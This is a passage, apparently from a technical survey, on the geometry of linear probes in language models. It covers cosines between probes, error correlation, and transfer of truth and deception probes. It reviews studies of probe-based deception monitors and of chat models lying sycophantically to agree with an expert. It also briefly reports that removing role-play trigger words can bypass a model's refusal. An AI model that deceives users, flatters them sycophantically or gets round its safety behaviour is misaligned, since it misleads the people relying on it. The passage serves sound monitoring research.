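Refitting a probe on different samples shows how much of the angle between two probes is sampling noise. Disjoint samples are better for this than overlapping ones, because probes that share training examples also share errors. Said and colleagues kept all the messages on a topic in the same half of the data for this reason. If two probes for the same concept, each fitted on one half, have an average cosine of 0.5, then a single concept could account for a cosine of 0.5 between probes for two supposedly different concepts fitted on samples of that size.

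When the full sample is available for the final probes, the expected cosine is higher than the split-half value. The sampling formula implies that doubling the data raises a cosine of $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$, which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown correction. For concepts A and B with split-half cosines $r_A$ and $r_B$, the benchmark for identical underlying directions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r_A}{1+r_A}\cdot\frac{2r_B}{1+r_B}}.$$

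Said and colleagues used this benchmark to compare sentiment directions from native Hausa texts with directions from translations. In the smallest Gemma model, the cosine between the native and human-translation directions was 0.46, against a benchmark of 0.64, but sampling noise could explain the gap. For machine translations, the cosine was 0.52 against a benchmark of 0.77, and the interval for the gap excluded zero. The benchmark assumes that the two directions have independent errors. When the researchers translated the native texts into English and back, all fifteen cosines across Hausa and Yoruba exceeded the benchmark, probably because the original and back-translated texts shared content.

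Probes trained on separate halves of the data can agree closely without capturing the intended concept. In one Yoruba case, the split-half cosine was 0.94, but the direction was almost identical to one that distinguished long sentences from short ones.

Comparisons between concepts should also keep the method, regularisation, preprocessing, layer and token position the same. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probe directions for each behaviour and interprets cosines well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". The directions do differ geometrically, but differences between methods could produce such cosines for a single behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues provide better evidence of different content by testing probes trained with a single method. In Qwen2.5-7B, LDA probes trained on one category of conflict had a mean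 balanced accuracy of 0.50 on other categories, compared with 0.68 on their own.

The remaining check is to compare the probes' scores on held-out inputs, and LDA gives a useful reference point here. Within a class, the covariance between the scores of any probe $w$ and those of the ideal LDA probe is $w^\top\Sigma_W\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta = w^\top\delta$, which is the gap between the class means of $w$'s scores. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

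$$\text{error correlation with LDA} = \frac{d'_w}{d'_{\text{LDA}}}.$$

If both classes have the same covariance and the LDA probe uses the true covariance, any linear probe's error correlation with the LDA probe equals the fraction of the best possible separation it achieves. A probe with 90% of the best possible separation therefore has an error correlation of 0.9 with the LDA probe. Two such probes must have an error correlation of at least 0.62 with each other, even if their directions are perpendicular.

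The accuracies in the instruction-conflict experiment come from different layers, so this formula does not apply to them directly. If one layer had produced all three, with bell-shaped scores and an ideal LDA probe, the probes' separations would be 3.76 for LDA, 2.81 for logistic regression and 1.76 for difference of means. The error correlations with LDA would then be 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.47 for difference of means, far above the raw cosines of 0.296 and 0.022.

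## When probes for different concepts overlap

Two probes for the same concept can be nearly perpendicular because of how researchers fitted them or how little data they used. A small cosine between probes for two different concepts may therefore have nothing to do with the concepts. There are still two theoretical reasons to expect different concepts to have nearly perpendicular directions, one involving how a network stores features and the other how those features affect its output.

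### Features that share a space

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes superposition, in which a network's features lie along overlapping directions, from a mere rotation. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the coordinate axes, every neuron responds to both, but rotating the axes separates them without loss. Five features in a two-dimensional space overlap no matter which axes one chooses.

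*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines which features have overlapping directions. In one experiment, a small network had to represent 20 features in ten dimensions. The features were divided into two sets of ten, and those in the same set tended to occur together. The network formed a "local almost-orthogonal basis" for each set, with nearly perpendicular directions within a set and overlap between the sets. When there were too few dimensions for this, as with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the two features in each pair side by side.

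The network removes the overlap within each set of ten directions, where the features occur together and would interfere most often. It does not reduce the overlap between sets below chance. If each set were exactly perpendicular, the typical cosine between directions from different sets would be 0.32, the same as between random directions in ten dimensions.

The features most likely to have perpendicular directions are the ones that occur together, and occurring together makes their probe scores correlated. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each is present in half of the inputs, and they agree (both present or both absent) on 80% of inputs. Two probes that read these features perfectly have a raw cosine of 0 but a score correlation of 0.6.

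The theory is also hard to apply to a trained network because nobody knows the network's features in advance. According to the survey, a researcher must first guess which properties of the input matter and then estimate their directions. A probe gives an imperfect estimate because its weights can differ greatly from the pattern that a concept produces in the activations.

### The causal inner product

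The second reason comes from a language model's last step, which compares a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the context with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next token. The probability of token $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ambiguity in this step, following work by Park and colleagues (2024). For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y)$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves all inner products, and therefore all probabilities, unchanged.

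The replacement does change angles. If $A$ stretches the first of two axes tenfold, the token directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ become $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98. We therefore cannot tell from the model's outputs which directions are perpendicular.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product, which they call *causal*, that makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary separately, as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes can. Their definition of a concept's direction also requires *causal selectivity*, meaning that moving the context vector along one concept's direction leaves the probabilities for a separately variable concept unchanged. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the result as a single geometry for probing and steering.

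Park and colleagues choose the inner product to produce perpendicularity, so it is a condition of their account rather than a finding. The account also assumes that each concept has a fixed direction and that a change in one concept need not change the others. It describes vectors at the model's output, whereas most probes read activations from middle layers, which later layers transform nonlinearly. Concepts that can vary separately may still occur together in most inputs.

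*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions, is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Angles between directions are meaningful if representations are equivalent only when they differ by a rotation, but if any invertible linear map is allowed, the cosine between two distinct directions can take any value between −1 and 1.

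The correlation between two probes' scores does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because for any invertible linear change to the activations, a matching change to each probe keeps its scores the same.

### Truth probes on different tasks

Researchers have examined overlap most closely for probes that detect truth. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. They found probes for different tasks were approximately perpendicular.

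Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on a mixture of tasks that left out the target, and performance on the target dropped substantially in every domain. The results were similar when they allowed only probes that were linear combinations of the six other tasks' probes. The activations formed a separate cluster for each task, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary to the difference between tasks.

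The drops in performance are better evidence of task-specific probes than the small cosines, which unrelated directions in a wide network would have anyway. But a direction that works on every task may still exist, and these training methods may have failed to find it.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports the same pattern for three sets of questions (ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA) in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most cosines between the correctness directions were below 0.17 in magnitude, and none exceeded 0.31. The paper concludes that the directions occupy nearly independent subspaces. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the separation was strongest, the largest cosine was 0.10. That is more than six times the typical cosine between isotropic random directions at this width, so the directions could share a component, with sampling noise making the measured cosine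 smaller.

### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues argue that neither poor transfer nor a small cosine rules out a shared direction. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain and others that work in only one or a few. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has a width of 8,192. They fitted logistic probes to layer 33 activations, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply.

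Their data covered five kinds of truth. For definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, they had about 1,200 statements each, half true (Paris is the capital of France) and half false (Berlin is the capital of France). For ethical truth, they adapted 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset.

Two more datasets concerned lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers, then asked again with the biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. It counted as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the expert's. The matching honest example used the same question and biography, but the expert agreed with the model. In the *expectation-inverted* dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie.

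Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain, but transfer varied widely.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| A kind of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

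An AUROC of 0.28 still indicates overlap, because reversing the probe's sign would give 0.72. The labels probably explain the reversed sign. True statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data, so a probe that partly detects literal truth learns it with the opposite sign.

Joint training succeeds even where a probe trained on one domain fails in another, which shows that general directions exist. Repeated-projection experiments on the same data support this. Ying and colleagues also removed all linearly readable information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they transferred to some domains and failed completely in others. The pattern of failures depended on what the researchers had removed and on the probe's training domain, so different pairs of domains appear to share different directions.

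Raw cosines did not reveal this structure because they were near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer, such as definitional and empirical truth. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the low effective dimension of their data. They put it at fewer than 100 in one place and fewer than 200 in another, and do not name the measure they used. Across pairs of datasets, the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, and the raw cosine explained 56%. They also cite Azizian and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.59 between raw cosine and transfer, which corresponds to 35% of the variance.

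The gap between the two cosines was smaller when they were used to rank the pairs. The squared rank correlation with AUROC was 0.95 for the covariance-weighted cosine and 0.75 for the raw one. The raw cosine therefore put the pairs in roughly the right order, but it poorly predicted how well a probe would transfer.

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probe directions were also more similar in the base models. They conclude that post-training separates sycophantic lying from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

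The evidence for the separation depends partly on how the probes were fitted. In two Qwen models, the directions moved apart only with a much stronger penalty on the probes' weights. The explanation of sycophancy is more speculative, because the change in geometry could be a by-product of whatever made the chat models more sycophantic.

### Why the covariance-weighted cosine tracks transfer

Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the very high $R^2$ of 0.98 to future work. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, suggests that the fit follows largely from algebra.

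Let $u$ be a probe trained on another domain and $v$ a probe trained on the test domain. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the test data and $\delta$ the difference between the means of the two test classes. Suppose that $v$ is approximately $c\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ for some positive number $c$, which is the LDA direction. Then

$$u^\top\Sigma v \;\approx\; c\,u^\top\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta \;=\; c\,u\cdot\delta.$$

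As in the previous section's LDA result, $u\cdot\delta$ is the gap between $u$'s mean scores on the two classes. The covariance-weighted cosine divides this gap by the standard deviation of $u$'s scores and by a number that depends only on $v$ and the test data. Within one test domain, it therefore measures how well $u$ separates the classes. Intuitively, a nearly perfect probe's scores are almost a copy of the labels, so a correlation with those scores is almost a correlation with the labels.

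With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels is $d'/\sqrt{d'^2+4}$, where $d'$ is its separation. The covariance-weighted cosine is the ratio of this quantity for the two probes:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) \;\approx\; \frac{d'_u/\sqrt{d'^2_u+4}}{d'_v/\sqrt{d'^2_v+4}}.$$

If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, each separation corresponds to an AUROC. The table gives the AUROC of $u$ when $v$ has a separation of 4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998.

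| Covariance-weighted cosine | AUROC of the transferred probe |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.998 |

These values lie within 0.03 of a straight line, so the derivation also explains why the relation looks linear. In the synthetic experiments by Ying and colleagues, the in-domain probe was an LDA probe, which meets the assumption by design, so a very high $R^2$ was almost guaranteed. Their language-model probes came from weakly regularised logistic regression with fewer training examples than coordinates, which does not necessarily give the LDA direction. The fit suggests that these probes behaved much like LDA probes on the test data.

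The covariance-weighted cosine cannot predict how a probe will perform on a kind of deception for which nobody has labelled examples. Computing it requires $v$, which must be trained on labelled data from the test domain, and anyone with that data can test $u$ on it directly.

Transfer does provide evidence about shared errors. By the same result, if $v$ is an ideal LDA probe, the error correlation between $u$ and $v$ is $d'_u/d'_v$. Suppose the empirical and definitional probes were both ideal, with AUROCs of 0.998. The definitional probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, so its error correlation with the empirical probe would be 0.81. The sycophancy probe has an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional statements, so its error correlation with the definitional probe would be 0.09. Both pairs could still have raw cosines near zero.

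### Kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured score correlations directly. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a system prompt had asked for honesty or dishonesty. The model's reply was the same factual statement in both cases, with its last five tokens left out so that the probe could not use whether the statement was true. Sixteen probes used prompts for different kinds of deception. They then correlated the probes' scores over all the responses in ten other datasets and grouped the probes by similarity.

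| Kinds of deception | Score correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | in a group by itself |

Natarajan and colleagues report score correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 for the first group and conclude that its six probes share a direction. These correlations pool honest and deceptive responses, so part of each comes from the signal that the probes are meant to share, but that part is modest at this level of accuracy. The best deception-specific probe for each dataset had an average AUROC of about 0.80. With bell-shaped scores and balanced classes, two such probes with unrelated errors would have a score correlation of 0.26, so a score correlation of 0.85 implies an error correlation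 of about 0.80.

Some of that error correlation may come from differences between the ten datasets, such as topic or response length, that raise or lower all the scores together. The correlation would then be lower within a single dataset. But a monitor that applies one threshold to mixed traffic would make these errors too.

The probes were partly specific to their own kinds of deception. On synthetic responses with a known kind of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three of the sixteen in half the cases. But several kinds of deception were easy for many of the probes to detect, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as evidence of a shared signal of deceptive intent.

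Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found much less agreement between probes trained on different datasets. The first dataset had factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, the second had role-play scenarios, and the third had answers that contradicted the model's estimated belief. Probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the datasets they were trained on. The table gives the transfer results for two of the models.

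| Trained on → tested on | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual → role-play | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Factual → belief | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Role-play → factual | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Role-play → belief | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Belief → factual | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Belief → role-play | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become increasingly disjoint as models grow. The values near 0.5 fit this conclusion, but the lowest ones do not. The factual probe scores 0.15 on the belief data, so it would score 0.85 with its sign reversed. By the formula above, a score of 0.15 corresponds to a covariance-weighted cosine of about −0.67 with a belief-data probe whose separation is 4. Likewise, the overlap between role-play and belief changed sign between 4B and 27B instead of disappearing.

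A mismatch between layers does not seem to explain the failures. When Kumar retrained each probe at the best layer for the test dataset, average transfer fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66 at 12B and from 0.60 to 0.57 at 27B. (The starting averages are higher than those of the full transfer results, which are 0.58 and 0.42.)

The labels are a more likely explanation. In the factual dataset, the model ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. At 4B and 27B, the sizes Kumar checked, the probe detected these examples as well as it detected the real lies. Kumar infers that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, not whether the model lied. The results may therefore describe the geometry of three sets of prompts as much as the geometry of three kinds of deception.

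Kumar also looked for significant principal components in the differences between deceptive and honest activations and found none, even within a single dataset. The test compared the eigenvalues with those found after randomly flipping the signs of the difference vectors. If each flip applies to a whole vector $\Delta$, it leaves $\Delta\Delta^\top$ unchanged, so it can affect the eigenvalues only by changing the mean that is subtracted in centring. The real eigenvalues then cannot exceed the random ones by more than a trivial amount. Consistent with this, the ratio of real to random for the first component was between 0.80 and 1.00 in all eight comparisons. The test therefore gives no evidence that deception lacks a common direction.

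In another of Kumar's experiments, which is more informative about overlap, probes restricted to the first ten principal components of the factual dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.977 in all four models. Even unrelated directions typically have a score correlation of at least 0.32 in ten dimensions, so probes that rely on the strongest components tend to overlap.

### Fifty-five categories of harm

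Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) report the most uniform set of probes in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained probes for 55 categories of harmful content, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on the outputs of attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they computed the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the 55 probe directions, a single component held at least 95% of the sum of squares in every layer but one. They call this an effective rank of 1, but this rank describes the spread of the probes, not of the activations.

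If the probes have equal lengths, this result implies a typical cosine of about 0.95 between any two of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness is close to a single direction. Another explanation is possible because the training data had only ten harmful prompts per category, and the safe examples were ten prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions.

Shared safe examples make probes similar even if the categories have nothing in common. Suppose the mean activations for all the categories and for the safe prompts were perpendicular vectors of equal length. A difference-of-means probe for category $k$ would be $\mu_k - \mu_{\text{safe}}$, and any two probes would have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract $\mu_{\text{safe}}$. The remaining similarity, up to 0.95, could come from harmfulness or from anything else that distinguishes the harmful prompts from Alpaca, such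 as their style.

Some of their other results point towards the second explanation. Mean accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts to 0.65 on harmful and safe prompts from two other datasets. In a test on separate text, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman".

### Directions made perpendicular

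Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, claim that different concepts are naturally perpendicular. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and applied *Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation*, which removes from each direction its components along the earlier ones. For two directions, the corrected second direction is

$$v' = v - \frac{u\cdot v}{u\cdot u}\,u,$$

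and therefore $u\cdot v' = u\cdot v - u\cdot v = 0$. The result is zero whatever the original angle, so two probes with a cosine of 0.9 would also come out perpendicular.

Palit and colleagues report that the largest cosine after this step was 0.069 in magnitude and conclude that orthogonality is "a property of the model's representational geometry". This does not follow, because the procedure would have produced small cosines from almost any starting directions.

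The 0.069 figure is puzzling, since a complete correction should leave only rounding error. An appendix describes the probe directions as differences of class means and does not mention Gram–Schmidt, so the cosines may come from uncorrected or partly corrected directions. They would then be real evidence about the model, but weak evidence of orthogonality, because 0.069 is more than three times the typical cosine between isotropic random directions at this model's width of 2,304.

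The probes also shared some sources. Palit and colleagues broke the model's computations into sparse features and used these to predict each probe's scores. One first-layer feature was among the strongest predictors of both the toxicity and sentiment scores. A fair test of their claim would apply the previous section's split-half and score comparisons to the uncorrected directions.

Perpendicular directions can also affect one another inside the network. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) uses perpendicular directions to analyse how safety fine-tuning shifts the activations of Llama 3 8B. A dominant direction governs refusal, and secondary directions correspond to role-playing and hypothetical narrative. The paper reports that the secondary directions promote or suppress the dominant one, and that removing the words that trigger these secondary directions can bypass the model's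 refusal.

### Conditions for high and low overlap

A simple model helps to reconcile these results. Let two difference-of-means probes be $u = c + a$ and $v = c + b$, where $c$ is a difference that both training sets contain and $a$ and $b$ are specific to each. If the inputs do not correlate the three parts, the score correlation is

$$\frac{c^\top\Sigma c}{\sqrt{(c^\top\Sigma c + a^\top\Sigma a)(c^\top\Sigma c + b^\top\Sigma b)}}.$$

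As in the earlier example of two probes that share a strong direction, the importance of the overlap depends on how much the activations vary along the shared part, not on how long that part is.

Overlap should therefore be high when probes share training examples or a style of prompt, as the harm probes and the first group of deception probes did. If one direction dominates the activations, a method that does not adjust for covariance increases the overlap, because both probes tend to point partly along that direction. The correlation between probe scores rises further when the concepts occur together, even if the probes have no shared part.

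Low overlap is most likely when each probe has its own positive and negative examples, the concepts vary independently in the monitored inputs, and no strong direction affects both scores. When two probes do overlap, the part they share can have opposite signs in each, as literal truth probably does in the expectation-inverted data. Their scores are then negatively correlated, and averaging them cancels some of the signal.

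If two probes are supposed to detect the same property, low overlap can mean that one of them doesn't work. In the extreme case, a probe whose errors are unrelated to those of an ideal LDA probe doesn't separate the classes at all.

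## Many orthogonal probes for one concept

Many linear probes can predict the same concept even though their directions are exactly perpendicular. Researchers have produced dozens of such probes by fitting a probe, removing its direction from the activations and fitting another. But a single edit to the activations can make every linear probe for the concept fail, which seems to contradict the idea that each probe is a separate source of evidence.

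### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) to remove a property such as gender from a model's representations. The method fits a probe $w$ and replaces every activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

This removes the component of $x$ along $w$, so the probe gives every input the same score. INLP then fits a new probe to the edited activations, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. Each new probe is perpendicular to all the earlier ones because the edited activations have no component along the earlier directions, so putting weight there would not improve the fit.

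Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated 7,500 male-associated words from 7,500 female-associated ones. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace.

### Perpendicular truth probes

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits a truth probe without labels. It turns each yes–no question into two statements, one for each answer, and the probe assigns them probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$ of being true. CCS chooses the direction that minimises

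$$(p_0 + p_1 - 1)^2 + \min(p_0, p_1)^2.$$

The first term rewards probabilities that sum to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of one half. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false, so researchers choose the sign afterwards.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran CCS repeatedly, forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to all previous ones. The experiments used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, and GPT-J, a general language model, and covered only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds measured. Roger concluded that, for most datasets, more than 20 orthogonal probes have similar accuracy and use "completely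 different information".

Ying and colleagues found something similar when they applied INLP to probes trained on all their domains of truth and lying together. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset about insider trading. The next four directions were also accurate across the domains. After removing these five, along with others that only some domains shared, they found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

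### Erasing a concept with one edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes cannot beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss, including logistic regression's. Under a convex loss, replacing each probe score with the average score for its class never increases the expected loss. If the classes have the same mean activation, they also have the same average score, so guessing that average every time does at least as well as the probe.

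To erase a binary concept from linear probes, an edit therefore has to remove the whole difference between the class means, $\delta$, and nothing else. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a binary concept and an invertible covariance matrix, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\bar{x})}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

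The LDA probe has direction $w$. LEACE uses this probe to estimate how much of $\delta$ an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along $\delta$. INLP with the same probe would subtract along $w$ instead, leaving a class difference of length $\lVert\delta\rVert\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. The next probe can use this remaining difference.

Projecting out a probe can leave most of $\delta$ intact. In the instruction-conflict experiment described earlier, the LDA and difference-of-means directions had a mean absolute cosine of 0.022. Projecting out a probe at that angle to $\delta$ would leave 99.98% of the length of $\delta$.

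LEACE is an *oblique* projection, meaning that it generally measures along one direction and subtracts along another, but erasing the concept doesn't require this. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) used an orthogonal projection along $\delta$, which also makes the class means equal. On the word-embedding task, one such projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 projections. Adding random projections afterwards reproduced INLP's other effects on the embeddings, which suggests that many of INLP's later projections did little that was specific to gender.

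Roger tried the same edit on the truth data. Removing the difference of means reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%, whereas removing a CCS direction had lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies. In another example, Belrose and colleagues removed information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier still scored above the majority-class baseline after INLP.

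The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In the first section's reduced example, a mean difference estimated from 100 examples has a cosine of about 0.69 with the true one, so projecting it out would leave about 73% of the true difference's length in new data.

A linear score can also have an AUROC above 0.5 when the class means are equal. Suppose a probe gives negative examples a score of 0, and gives positive examples a score of 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes have a mean score of 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. A concept can also remain readable within subgroups. After applying LEACE to chest X-ray embeddings, He and colleagues could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

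### A two-dimensional example

A two-coordinate example shows how an orthogonal probe can work even when a single edit would erase the concept. The class means differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$, and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

The optimal probe is $(1, -0.8)$. Its mean scores for the two classes differ by 1, and its within-class variance is $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$, so its separation is $1/0.6 = 1.67$. The only perpendicular direction is $(0.8, 1)$. Its mean scores differ by 0.8 and its variance is $0.64 + 1 + 1.28 = 2.92$, so its separation is 0.47. The optimal probe has an AUROC of 0.88, and the perpendicular one has an AUROC of 0.63.

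The covariance between the optimal and perpendicular probes' scores within a class is 0.288, so their error correlation is $0.288/(0.6 \times 1.71) = 0.28$. The perpendicular probe carries some signal but shares some of the optimal probe's errors.

The table compares three ways to edit this data when the classes are equally large. Each edit leaves the overall mean in place.

| Edit | Length of remaining class difference | Best remaining separation | Mean squared change |
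|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection along the optimal probe | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Orthogonal projection along $\delta$ | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

Projecting along $\delta$ and applying LEACE both remove the class difference. The projection makes the first coordinate constant, while LEACE keeps the part of it that can be predicted linearly from the second, which is 0.8 times the second coordinate (both measured from their means).

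### Why a useful probe shares errors with the optimal one

The error correlation of 0.28 equals the ratio of the two separations, 0.47/1.67, by the rule derived earlier for LDA probes. With any other error correlation, adding or subtracting a small amount of the second probe would produce a probe with greater separation than the optimal one, which is impossible. Any second probe with nonzero separation therefore has errors correlated with those of the optimal probe, even if the two probes are perpendicular.

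Two suboptimal probes can have unrelated errors, but the rule limits how many accurate probes can. Suppose the best linear probe for a dataset is 95% accurate, and 20 others are each 91% accurate. If the scores are normally distributed, the best probe has a separation of 3.29 and the others have 2.68, so each of the 20 has an error correlation of 0.82 with the best probe. Any two of the 20 must have an error correlation of at least 0.33, and the average over all pairs must be at least 0.65.

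If the 20 probes had completely unrelated errors, the best probe would have a separation of at least $\sqrt{20} \times 2.68 = 12$, which corresponds to about one error in a billion. That accuracy is implausible for ordinary question-answering datasets, so Roger's probes almost certainly share many errors. Roger did not report the error correlations, which would show how many they share.

### Shared signal or separate copies

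In a comment on Roger's post, Burns suggested that the orthogonal probes might all find the same two clusters of activations. Many hyperplanes can separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and the probes perpendicular to those hyperplanes can point in very different directions while making the same predictions.

Another of Roger's results fits this explanation. On some easy datasets, random directions averaged 75% accuracy once their signs were chosen to match the labels. If scores are bell-shaped and the variation within each class is spread over many directions, this accuracy implies that the class difference accounts for half of the total variance. The participation ratio would then be at most 4, and even unrelated probes would tend to have strongly correlated scores.

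Alex Mennen, another commenter, gave an example in which many orthogonal probes read one signal. Every coordinate of an activation equals the same quantity $X$ plus a tiny amount of independent noise. A probe that reads any one coordinate recovers $X$ almost perfectly, and all these probes are orthogonal to each other. Subtracting the average of the coordinates from each coordinate removes $X$ completely. The probes are therefore redundant readings of one signal, and any error that comes from $X$ itself appears in all of them.

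A network could instead encode a concept several times with separate noise. The orthogonal probes would then make mostly different errors, and the best linear probe would be much more accurate than any one of them. One edit would still erase the concept, because the differences along the separate directions add up to a single vector $\delta$. We can therefore tell separate copies from shared noise by measuring how correlated the probes' errors are, but not by checking whether erasure succeeds.

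In both cases, each probe captures only part of the class difference. The squared cosines between $\delta$ and a set of perpendicular directions cannot sum to more than 1, so if 20 probes have equal cosines with $\delta$, each cosine is at most 0.22. Such probes work well only if each class varies little along their directions. An activation space with thousands of low-variance directions can contain many such probes.

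Adding noise to the activations is another way to study redundancy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) defines a layer's *critical noise* as the smallest tested noise level at which a trained probe's accuracy drops below 60%, so a layer with low critical noise is fragile. In one experiment, probes for moral content reached almost the same peak accuracy (0.74 to 0.75) on three versions of a small language model fine-tuned on different texts. The mean critical noise was 5.63 for the version trained on repeated moral statements, and 6.94 and 7.38 for the two trained on natural texts.

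Reblitz-Richardson notes that the measure responds to both redundancy and the size of the gap between the classes, without separating them. The reason is that noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate changes a probe's separation to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the class means along the probe direction and $s$ is the original within-class standard deviation. With bell-shaped scores, accuracy falls to 60% when the separation is about 0.5, so if the added noise dominates, the critical noise is about $2m$. A probe that combines four perpendicular copies of a concept, each with a gap of 1, has $m = 2$. A probe that reads a single copy with a gap of 2 also has $m = 2$, so the two are equally resistant to large amounts of noise.

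Activation scale also affects the result. In the model that Reblitz-Richardson studied, activations grew about eightfold from early to late layers, which made the late layers seem 7 to 15 times as robust as the early ones. Adjusting for scale reduced the difference to about twofold. Comparisons within a layer avoid this problem but do not show whether two probes make the same errors.

### Orthogonal steering vectors

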